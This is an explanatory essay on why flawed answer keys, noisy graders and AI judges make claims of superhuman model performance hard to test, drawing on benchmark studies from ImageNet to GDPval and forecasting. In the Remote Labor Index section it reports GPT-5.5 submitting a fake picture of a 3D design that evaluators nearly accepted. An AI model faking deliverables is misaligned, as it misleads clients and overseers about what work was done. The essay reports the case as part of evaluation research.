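Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on 8 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 92. A human expert makes four of the same mistakes as the key and gets three other questions wrong. The expert earns 89 marks on the 92 questions where the key is right and 4 for the shared mistakes, for a total of 93, which is one more than the model scored with no mistakes.

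The same key can also make a model look better than an expert who knows more. Suppose a model that imitates the markers repeats all eight of their mistakes and gets four other questions wrong, while a better-informed expert repeats none of the eight and gets three others wrong. Scored against the key, the model has four errors and the expert has eleven.

| | Questions answered correctly | Score against the key |
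|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100 | 92 |
| Expert who shares four of the key's mistakes | 93 | 93 |
| Imitator that shares all eight | 88 | 96 |
| Expert who shares none | 97 | 89 |

The imitator leads the better-informed expert by 7 points and is really 9 points worse. In general,

score = correct answers − correct answers that the key has wrong + mistakes shared with the key.

Mistakes in the answer key do less harm when nobody else shares them. If they are spread randomly across the questions, they lower everyone's score by about 8 per cent but don't change the ranking.

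Models that imitate people are especially likely to share the mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key consists of the most common answers among people like the model's demonstrators. Greedy sampling from a perfect imitator produces those same answers, so the model scores 100 per cent, while demonstrators lose a mark whenever their answer differs from the most common one. The model therefore seems to outperform them all, even if the most common answers are usually wrong.

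### When human judgment defines the answer

For some questions, the right answer is defined by what people think. Cunningham gives the example of a sentence's meaning. If nearly all readers understand a sentence one way, that is its meaning, and no model can disagree with all of them and be right. A model can still outscore individual people, either because it is more consistent or because experts wrote the answer key and amateurs took the test. Content moderation is similar when the correct decision is whatever most paid raters, or a senior employee, would decide.

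Whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on what radiologists think, and their readings of a scan are only estimates. A model could be right where every radiologist is wrong, but if the answer key were made from their readings, the model's correct answer would be scored as an error.

Cunningham suggests two ways around this problem for photographs. Researchers could take new pictures of known objects, so that the label comes from the object itself. They could also blur existing pictures after people have labelled the sharp originals. The labellers would then know more than anyone taking the test, although they may still have mislabelled some of the originals.

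When the answer depends on people's judgment and they disagree, there may be no single right answer. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people at a conference whether "line" means the same thing in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". Eleven said yes and 14 said no. The question came from a published test that accepts only "yes", but answering "yes" doesn't mean a model understands the word better than the 14 people who said no.

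### How often keys are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for labelling mistakes in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged items whose labels disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was checked. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it, and about half of the flagged labels were errors by this standard. The error rate averaged at least 3.3 per cent across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick drawings.

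For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the estimated rate of label errors was 6 per cent, but the program that flagged suspect labels had missed many errors. Experts spent 67 seconds on each picture, compared with the workers' 5, and found problems with 16 per cent of the labels the program hadn't flagged. This raised the estimate to nearly 20 per cent. More than half of the additional problems were pictures that showed two of the categories, so the original label was incomplete rather than wrong.

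Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the order almost reversed on the roughly 1,400 mislabelled pictures for which the workers agreed on a better label. On those pictures, switching from the original labels to the corrected ones moved the large network NASNet from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely.

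Part of this reversal is automatic, because a model that gives the wrong label can't also give the corrected one. The corrections may also have favoured ResNet-18, because the alternative labels the workers saw came from the predictions of ResNet-50, a closely related network.

Experts wrote the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, but the selection process let mistakes through. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the exam's makers collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, offering prizes of up to $5,000 per question. They tested each submission on leading models and rejected it if the models gave the proposed answer. When the proposed answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly was marked wrong, so the question passed.

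This filter can turn a low error rate into a high one. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. If each attempt had been a separate question, and 3 per cent had wrong answers and all passed, those 2,100 faulty questions would have made up 16 per cent of the ones that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked the questions but missed some mistakes.

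FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, estimated that about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. The exam's makers later estimated an error rate of 18 per cent in their own check.

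In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. Outside specialists reviewed each question, leading models tried it eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The table shows how the corrections changed some models' scores on the text-only questions.

| Model | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after |
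|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 25% | 36% |

The first two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed. Many of the models' apparent mistakes on these questions were evidently errors in the exam. The models' confidence had also been a sign of these errors. On these questions, the typical gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 points to 28 after the corrections. Some of the improvement could be circular, though, because models helped find and fix the errors, which may have moved the new key towards answers that models tend to give.

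One of the corrections is debatable. The question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The task was to say how often drafted tokens should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the chip does different calculations for the two jobs and the results differ a little. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, as the theory implies, but an engineer might prefer the original.

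Mistakes in the key matter more as scores rise. The best model that Phan and colleagues tested scored 13 per cent on the exam's text-only questions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 40 per cent on them before the corrections. If a fifth of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 80 per cent.

### "Superhuman" scores in language understanding

Claims that a model beats people also depend on how well researchers tested the people. Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The leading systems had overtaken the human score on six of them.

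On seven of the tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions the systems answered. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, had 3,245 test questions, and people answered 100 of them. Their score of 89 per cent therefore has a margin of error of about 6 points, more than the best system's lead of 3.4 points.

The people were mostly online workers, whose pay for one reading task averaged $3.60 an hour. For another task, the researchers gave no pay rate, and people got 18.2 per cent of the true-or-false judgments wrong. On most of the tasks, the human score came from a majority vote among several workers. A system that beat this score had passed Cunningham's medium standard, but only for a group of casual readers, and nobody had tested the best readers.

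The key also penalised careful reading. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "yes" as the answer to whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad. In another task, the key marks "mass of the object" as correct and "the object's mass" as incorrect.

The systems had an advantage on such questions because they had trained on examples from the same datasets. In one task, the reader decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. When a speaker in the passage says "I don't think" before the statement, the answer key usually lists the statement as contradicted. A system that has learned this pattern gives the answer in the key, though a careful reader may object that one person's doubt doesn't make a statement false.

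Declerck and colleagues also cite Nangia and Bowman's study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions on which all five human annotators agreed, human scores rose relative to the systems' scores by more than 3 points on average. Some of that shift was inevitable, since the filter removed questions people disagreed on. But on some tasks the systems scored lower on these clear-cut questions than on the full test, which suggests that they had been relying on quirks in the labels.

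Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence showed neither that the systems were superhuman nor that people were better. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that these scores no longer indicate who would do better. But the problems with the comparison apply to any new test that people take under worse conditions than the model does.

### Keeping the experts' disagreement

A key with one answer per question also hides how much the experts disagreed. Guan and colleagues kept the disagreement between eye doctors by training their network to predict each doctor's grades separately, but they still tested it against a single consensus grade.

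An answer key can also record disagreement among experts. If six out of ten doctors see cancer in a scan, the key can record 60 per cent, and a model that predicts 60 per cent gets the best score. This works well when the experts' judgment defines the answer. For cancer, the score measures how well the model predicts doctors' opinions. If the patient has cancer, a model that predicts 95 per cent is closer to the truth than one that predicts 60, but scores worse.

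Leaving out disputed questions causes a different problem because it removes many of the questions experts find hard, where a model that knows more than they do has the most room to outperform them.

### Correcting for imperfect markers

Adding markers helps when their errors are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, but some random error remains unless there are very many markers.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how much random error remains in human comparisons of translation systems. Even a perfect predictor of the better system would have seemed wrong in about 5 per cent of comparisons, because the number of human ratings was limited. Automatic scoring formulas are biased but consistent, and they could beat human raters when there were few ratings or the systems were nearly equal. Wei and Jia define true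 quality as the average of infinitely many human ratings, so a bias that all raters share doesn't count as an error.

In adjudication, experts discuss the cases on which they disagree until they settle on an answer. This catches oversights such as those in the study by Krause and colleagues, where the majority of ophthalmologists sometimes missed tiny bulges in blood vessels. A network that spotted them would have scored lower against a majority-vote key. But discussion usually covers only the disputed cases, so it usually misses mistakes that all the experts share. Northcutt and colleagues warn that a corrected label can be wrong even when all five reviewers agree on it.

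Researchers can also estimate each marker's error rate and give the more reliable markers more weight. A method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 does this without a trusted answer key. It estimates the right answers from the votes, uses them to estimate each marker's reliability, and repeats both steps until the results settle. It assumes that markers make mistakes independently of one another on items with the same right answer. The program that Northcutt and colleagues used assumes that the chance of each mistake depends only on an item's true category. Both assumptions fail when a tumour is so faint that most doctors overlook it, because the faintness makes all of them more likely to make the same mistake.

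Recent work deals with a cheaper kind of marker, a language model that judges another model's answers. Suppose the judge flags a share d of the wrong answers and, by mistake, a share f of the right ones. If the model being tested is wrong on a share θ of questions, the judge flags

f + (d − f) · θ

of its answers, so θ is (share flagged − f)/(d − f). If d is 80 per cent, f is 10 per cent and the judge flags 24 per cent, the real error rate is 0.14/0.70, or 20 per cent.

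Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this relation in *Noisy but Valid* to certify that a model's error rate is below a set limit. They estimate d and f from a small set of answers that people have also marked, and allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

That uncertainty can be large. Suppose people mark 100 answers and find 20 wrong, while the judge marks another 10,000. Correcting the judge's total gives an error rate of 20 per cent, with a margin of about 9 points either way. The 100 human marks alone give a margin of about 8, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts makes this estimate slightly less precise. Feng and colleagues work out how good a judge has to be before its verdicts help.

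Other methods combine the two sets of marks more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference starts with the share of answers that the judge flags in the large set, then corrects it by the average difference between the human and machine marks in the small set. In the same example, its margin is about 7 points.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate θ, d and f together and keep d and f within a range that is plausible given the human marks. Their method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with simpler methods. Letting the judge's reliability vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30 per cent.

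All of these methods treat the human marks as correct. If the human markers wrongly reject 5 per cent of right answers, they will record a true error rate of 20 per cent as 24 per cent. Collecting more verdicts from the judge will then only make researchers more certain of the wrong figure.

### When markers and model err together

Suppose researchers find, as above, that a judge flags 80 per cent of one model's wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. They then use the judge on a model from its own family, and it catches only half of the wrong answers because the two make many of the same mistakes. The new model is also wrong 20 per cent of the time, but the judge flags just 18 per cent of its answers, which the correction converts to an estimated error rate of 11 per cent. Having people mark a sample of the new model's answers would expose the problem, provided they don't make the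 same mistakes.

If markers share the same mistakes, their answers alone can't reveal it. Suppose three markers all get the same 8 questions wrong on a test of 100, and a perfect model answers those 8 correctly and matches the markers on the rest. The record looks the same as it would if the markers were right and the model had made 8 mistakes. Voting favours the markers, they have no disagreements to discuss, and any reliability estimate based on agreement ranks them above the model. A model trained on the markers' writing might agree with them on all 100 questions and so seem to confirm the key. Only evidence that doesn't depend on the markers' opinions, such as a biopsy, can show which answers are right.

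## Testing a model against experts without an answer key

No test can show which of two business plans, translations or short stories is better the way a biopsy can show whether a patient has cancer, so researchers usually ask experts to compare a model's output with a person's. Other methods rely less on expert opinion, and a few, such as waiting to see whether a forecast comes true, hardly rely on it at all.

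### Blind comparisons of finished work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. The tasks had taken them about seven hours each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's work with the models' work, without labels showing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists later scores of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

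These scores count ties as successes, so a model whose output exactly matched every professional's work would score 100 per cent. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1 per cent of its comparisons, so it was better than the professionals overall only if it won more than 15.1 per cent outright. The combined figure for wins and ties does not show whether it did.

In each task, the model also competes against one experienced professional, not the best in the field. Suppose the model beats typical professionals 85 per cent of the time and the top expert beats them 95 per cent of the time. Under the Elo formula, the model is about 300 points ahead of the typical professional and the top expert is about 510 points ahead, so the model would win only 23 per cent of its contests with the top expert.

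Graders in GDPval agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. A rough estimate of their accuracy ignores ties and assumes that each grader independently recognises the better work with probability a. Two graders then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.71 when a is about 0.82. Even a model whose work was always better would therefore win only about 82 per cent of comparisons judged by one grader, or 92 per cent of those decided by a majority of three. If graders share a misguided taste, they will agree more often than if they judged independently, but their judgements will be less accurate.

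Graders partly reward presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. The Decoder (2025) notes that the Claude model lagged far behind people on plain text tasks despite its high overall score. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work and its layouts. This eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs and cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86 to 64 per cent. The model's win rate rose by 5 points.

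Substance mattered too, since the most common reason for preferring the professional's work was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. But the comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

### Would a client pay for it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a more practical standard to 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether the agent completed the project at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept its work.

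In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November. The agents' setup and budgets also contributed to the improvement. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, a second agent criticised the agents' drafts as a demanding client would. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

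Even at 41.3 per cent, Fable 5.2 fell short of the freelancer on most projects. The same model can also score very differently on the index and GDPval. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9 per cent of GDPval comparisons, but its work passed in only 6.3 per cent of the index's freelance projects. GDPval's tasks are shorter and include all the context the model needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request left some of it out.

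*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also tested six models, using tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

Scale Labs, which helped to develop the Remote Labor Index, reports that its evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence that their judgments are reliable if nearly all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree 95 per cent of the time, because both would usually choose "fail". Agreement will be more informative now that evaluators pass the best model's work on about two projects in five.

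None of these commercial models learned only by imitation, so their scores can't be attributed to imitation alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, attributes the model's abilities to both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Replacing the expert graders

Expert grading is slow (each GDPval comparison took more than an hour), so researchers often use a language model as the judge. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), such a judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons, or 72 per cent. Experts agree with each other at about the same rate, but with so few comparisons, the judge's figure has a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

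A judge that works on older models may fail on newer ones. The Center for AI Safety, the other developer of the Remote Labor Index, calibrated AI judges on earlier agents and then tried them on the models of July 2026. 新智元 reports that the judges put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times the actual figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D design, and the deception became apparent only when someone opened the design file. A human grader who looked only at the picture could have made the same mistake.

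In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. The correlations between the judges' rankings of nine chatbots and the users' ranking varied from 0.17 to 0.89. Three of the five judges also favoured chatbots from their own developer. Han and Kim cite another analysis in which users agreed with only 60.6 per cent of the verdicts that twelve AI judges had reached unanimously. Only one user voted on each of those comparisons, so some of the disagreement probably reflects careless or unusual votes.

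The firm Artificial Analysis now uses GDPval's tasks to rate models against one another. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra should win about 44 per cent of their comparisons. Such ratings can rank models long after human work stops being a useful baseline, but they don't compare models with people.

### Readers of literary prose

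Taste matters even more in fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with a master of fine arts (MFA) degree to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Language models did the same, at first using only instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately for 30 of these authors, each time on the author's complete works. Readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them.

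The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 with MFA training | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| 516 with a college education | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

The two groups reached opposite verdicts on the quality of the prompted models' writing. The college-educated readers also agreed little among themselves. Their chance-corrected agreement on quality was 0.08, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers. A finding that "people prefer the model" can therefore mean different things depending on whom a study recruits.

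Fine-tuning also removed habits that give AI writing away, such as clichés. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more likely the detector rated a passage to be AI-written, the less the MFA-trained readers liked it. After fine-tuning, this link largely disappeared. The readers may have changed their minds because the writing had improved, because it no longer reminded them of a chatbot, or both.

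This fine-tuning was imitation learning, although ChatGPT had already learned from human preferences. The fine-tuned models outdid MFA-trained writers at sounding like Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, whose work supplied the training text, but nobody compared the models with new passages by those authors. The models also wrote only short passages, so they didn't have to sustain a plot.

### Asking experts to improve the model's answer

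Asking experts to improve a model's answer can test it more thoroughly than asking them to choose between two answers, because an editor looks for something to fix. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, doctors wrote some answers from scratch and tried to improve others that a model had written. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that unaided doctors scored lowest. Doctors who edited model answers could improve on those from September 2024 models, but not on those from GPT-4.1 and o3, the models available in April 2025.

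The doctors had a large advantage, because anyone who saw nothing to fix could return the answer unchanged. If their edits still brought no gain, they probably found few mistakes they could correct, but they may instead have introduced as many mistakes as they fixed. If 90 of a model's 100 answers are right, and the doctors correct five of the wrong ones but spoil five of the right ones, the score stays at 90 even though they corrected half of the model's mistakes. Researchers can tell these cases apart by having other experts examine each edit.

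The scoring is also open to doubt. GPT-4.1 marked every answer, including its own, using about 48,000 medical criteria. Its marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors' marks agreed with each other, but a mistake that doctors and the model both make could still go unnoticed. Completeness was one of the five scoring categories, and this favours a model that lists every possibility over a doctor who gives short, sound advice.

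Both models had learned from rewards as well as from human text, so their lead may not have come from the text alone. The test showed that these doctors could not raise the score, but a specialist with more time or a scoring method that detects rarer mistakes might still have exposed errors.

### Giving the judges more context

In 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators do. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations, and adds that parity doesn't mean the machine is better.

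Under this definition, a small or insensitive test makes parity easier to reach. Suppose judges prefer the human translation for 58 per cent of documents. That lead is statistically significant with 178 documents, but with 50 it could easily be chance, and the machine would count as equal.

Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations as isolated sentences and as whole articles. Some judged how well each version conveyed the Chinese text, and others saw only the English and judged how well it read.

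| Judgment | Preferred human | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

When judging meaning, the professionals showed no significant preference between human and machine translations of isolated sentences, but they preferred the human translations of whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine gave it three different names, one of which referred to Twitter. Each sentence might seem acceptable alone, but the changing names would confuse someone reading the whole article.

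Läubli and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Antonio Toral and colleagues, which found that a judge's expertise matters. The study also examined a flaw in the test material. Some of the "Chinese" articles had been translated from English, and translating them back is a different task from translating original Chinese writing. Läubli and colleagues used only articles first written in Chinese.

The system they tested had learned largely from human translations, so this is closer to a test of imitation than most of the comparisons with chatbots. It also translated each sentence separately. Current language models can process a whole article before translating it, so the 2018 result is a poor guide to how they compare with professionals in 2026. Finding out would take a new test with whole documents, original source texts and expert judges. The human versions would also have to come from good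 translators with enough time, because matching hurried work would show little about how a model compares with professionals at their best.

### Helping experts to find mistakes

An expert who overlooks a flaw may recognise it once somebody points it out. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model, partly with rewards, to criticise computer code. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The model also reported faults that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many faults as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

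In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the human judges could not. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one. The researchers could measure this gain because they already knew the answers. The judges lacked only the text, which the debaters could quote to them, but a dispute over an unusual diagnosis may have no such passage to quote.

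Better detection helps only if false alarms rise by less than detection does. If d and f are again the shares of flawed and sound work that judges flag, the gap they see between two sets of work is (d − f) times the real one. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's reports are flawed and 30 per cent of the experts' reports are. Judges who catch half of the flawed reports and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the sound ones see a gap of 4.5 points. If a critic raises these rates to 70 and 15 per cent, the gap they see grows only to 5.5 points. If false alarms also rose by 20 points, the gap would stay at 4.5 points.

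A critic that misses the same mistakes as the model can rate the model too highly, as can an AI judge grading a model from its own family. Adding known mistakes to both the model's and the experts' reports would reveal this problem, provided that the added mistakes resemble the ones the model makes.

### Checking whether answers contradict each other

A novice can sometimes detect an error by a model that plays chess far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. If the model's estimate changes after the rotation, the novice can tell that at least one of the two estimates is wrong without knowing which.

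Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. They ask a model questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then check whether its answers are related in that way. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. Testers can check this before anybody knows the result.

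They tested Leela Chess Zero, whose estimates run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Besides transforming the board, they swapped the two sides' positions, played forced moves, where only one move was legal, and played the move that Leela itself recommended. None of these changes should alter the estimate much.

| Check | Positions | Estimates differing by more than 0.05 | Estimates differing by more than 0.5 |
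|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, its estimate fell to zero, because White could now force checkmate. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

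These contradictions also put a lower limit on the size of the error. If two positions have the same true value t and the model's estimates are a and b, then

|a − t| + |b − t| ≥ |a − b|.

If two estimates of the same quantity differ by 0.5, their errors add up to at least 0.5, so at least one estimate is off by 0.25 or more.

Passing such checks proves much less than failing them, because consistent answers can all be wrong. A program that called every position a draw would pass all four. A biologist in 1950 who always gave the number of human chromosomes as 48, when it is 46, would also have been consistent. The checks also can't show that a model is more accurate than experts, but giving experts the same pairs of questions would show whether they or the model contradict themselves more often. The eye doctors who changed 29 per cent of their grades on a second look would have failed many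 such checks.

Leela learned by self-play, so it did not copy its lapses from humans. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in chatbots trained on human text and preferences. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse in later years, which is impossible for a record. When asked to decide on bail, GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant it to a suspect with more crimes on record.

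### Waiting for the result

Forecasts need no expert judge once the event has happened. Researchers often score them by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these is the Brier score, and lower is better. If an event really has a probability p, a forecast of q has an expected score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

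The first part is luck that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's own error. The score is best when q equals p, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating.

Luck makes small differences in skill hard to measure. Suppose every event in a test has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70 per cent while another always says 60. The first forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01, and it would take about 320 unrelated questions for a typical lead to be statistically significant. Questions about the same election or war provide less evidence, because one surprise can decide them all.

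The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test, ForecastBench, that compares language models with superforecasters, people with long records of unusually accurate forecasts. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. Extending the trend suggested that the models would match them around November 2026, with a margin of error of a year or more. The human score was based on the group's median forecast rather than its best member's. The leading models had trained on rewards as well as text.

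Medical results take longer and are often incomplete. Fluri and colleagues point out that if a suspect stays in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would reoffend. The same problem arises when a model recommends surgery and the doctor decides against it, because nobody learns how the operation would have gone.

A trial can compare a model with doctors without an answer key by choosing at random which of them decides each patient's treatment. But it needs many patients. If 10 per cent of patients die under the doctors' decisions and 9 per cent under the model's, each group needs about 13,500 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would also compare the model only with ordinary doctors unless the researchers recruited the best.

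Outcomes can also expose errors shared by a whole group of experts, as survival times did in the Hodgkin's disease study that Dawes described.

In games, ratings identify the best expert, and the result of a match needs no interpretation. But a win doesn't show which moves were good, and a program can beat a champion despite lapses like those Fluri and colleagues found in Leela. The strongest chess and Go programs also learned from the results of games.

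Mathematics allows an even stricter test, because the program Lean can check every step of a proof. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5 found a new proof of a long-standing result about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before some pattern has to appear, and Lean later verified it. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to judge the argument.

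How a model's checked proof compares with the work of experts depends on whether they had already proved the theorem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the model's achievement was its speed and care. When a model proves something that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove, it has outperformed them on that problem, though not necessarily in the rest of mathematics. Both Claude models had training beyond imitation.

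### Which designs can show that a model beats the best expert

Experts may stop preferring human work because the model has overtaken them, because the two are equally good, or because the remaining differences are too subtle to notice. Only some study designs can distinguish between these explanations.

| Design | What a good result for the model shows | Can it show that the model beats the best expert? |
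|---|---|---|
| Blind preference | Judges like its work at least as much | Only if the best expert takes part and judges can recognise better work |
| Editing by experts | Experts can't raise its score | No, since they may miss mistakes |
| More context, critics or debate | Its work survives closer inspection | Only if judges can confirm what the inspection turns up |
| Consistency checks | It seldom contradicts itself | No |
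| Forecasts and patient outcomes | It comes closer to what happened, or patients do better | Yes, with the best expert and enough cases |
| Games and checked proofs | It won, or solved the problem | Yes, for that game or problem |

Researchers also have to pick the best expert fairly. Suppose a hundred equally skilled experts each answer 100 questions and have an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right. The highest scorer will get about 90 through luck alone. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time would seem to lose to that person, although it is better than all hundred. If researchers choose the expert with one set of questions and compare that person with the model on a new set, the expert's score should fall back to about 80.
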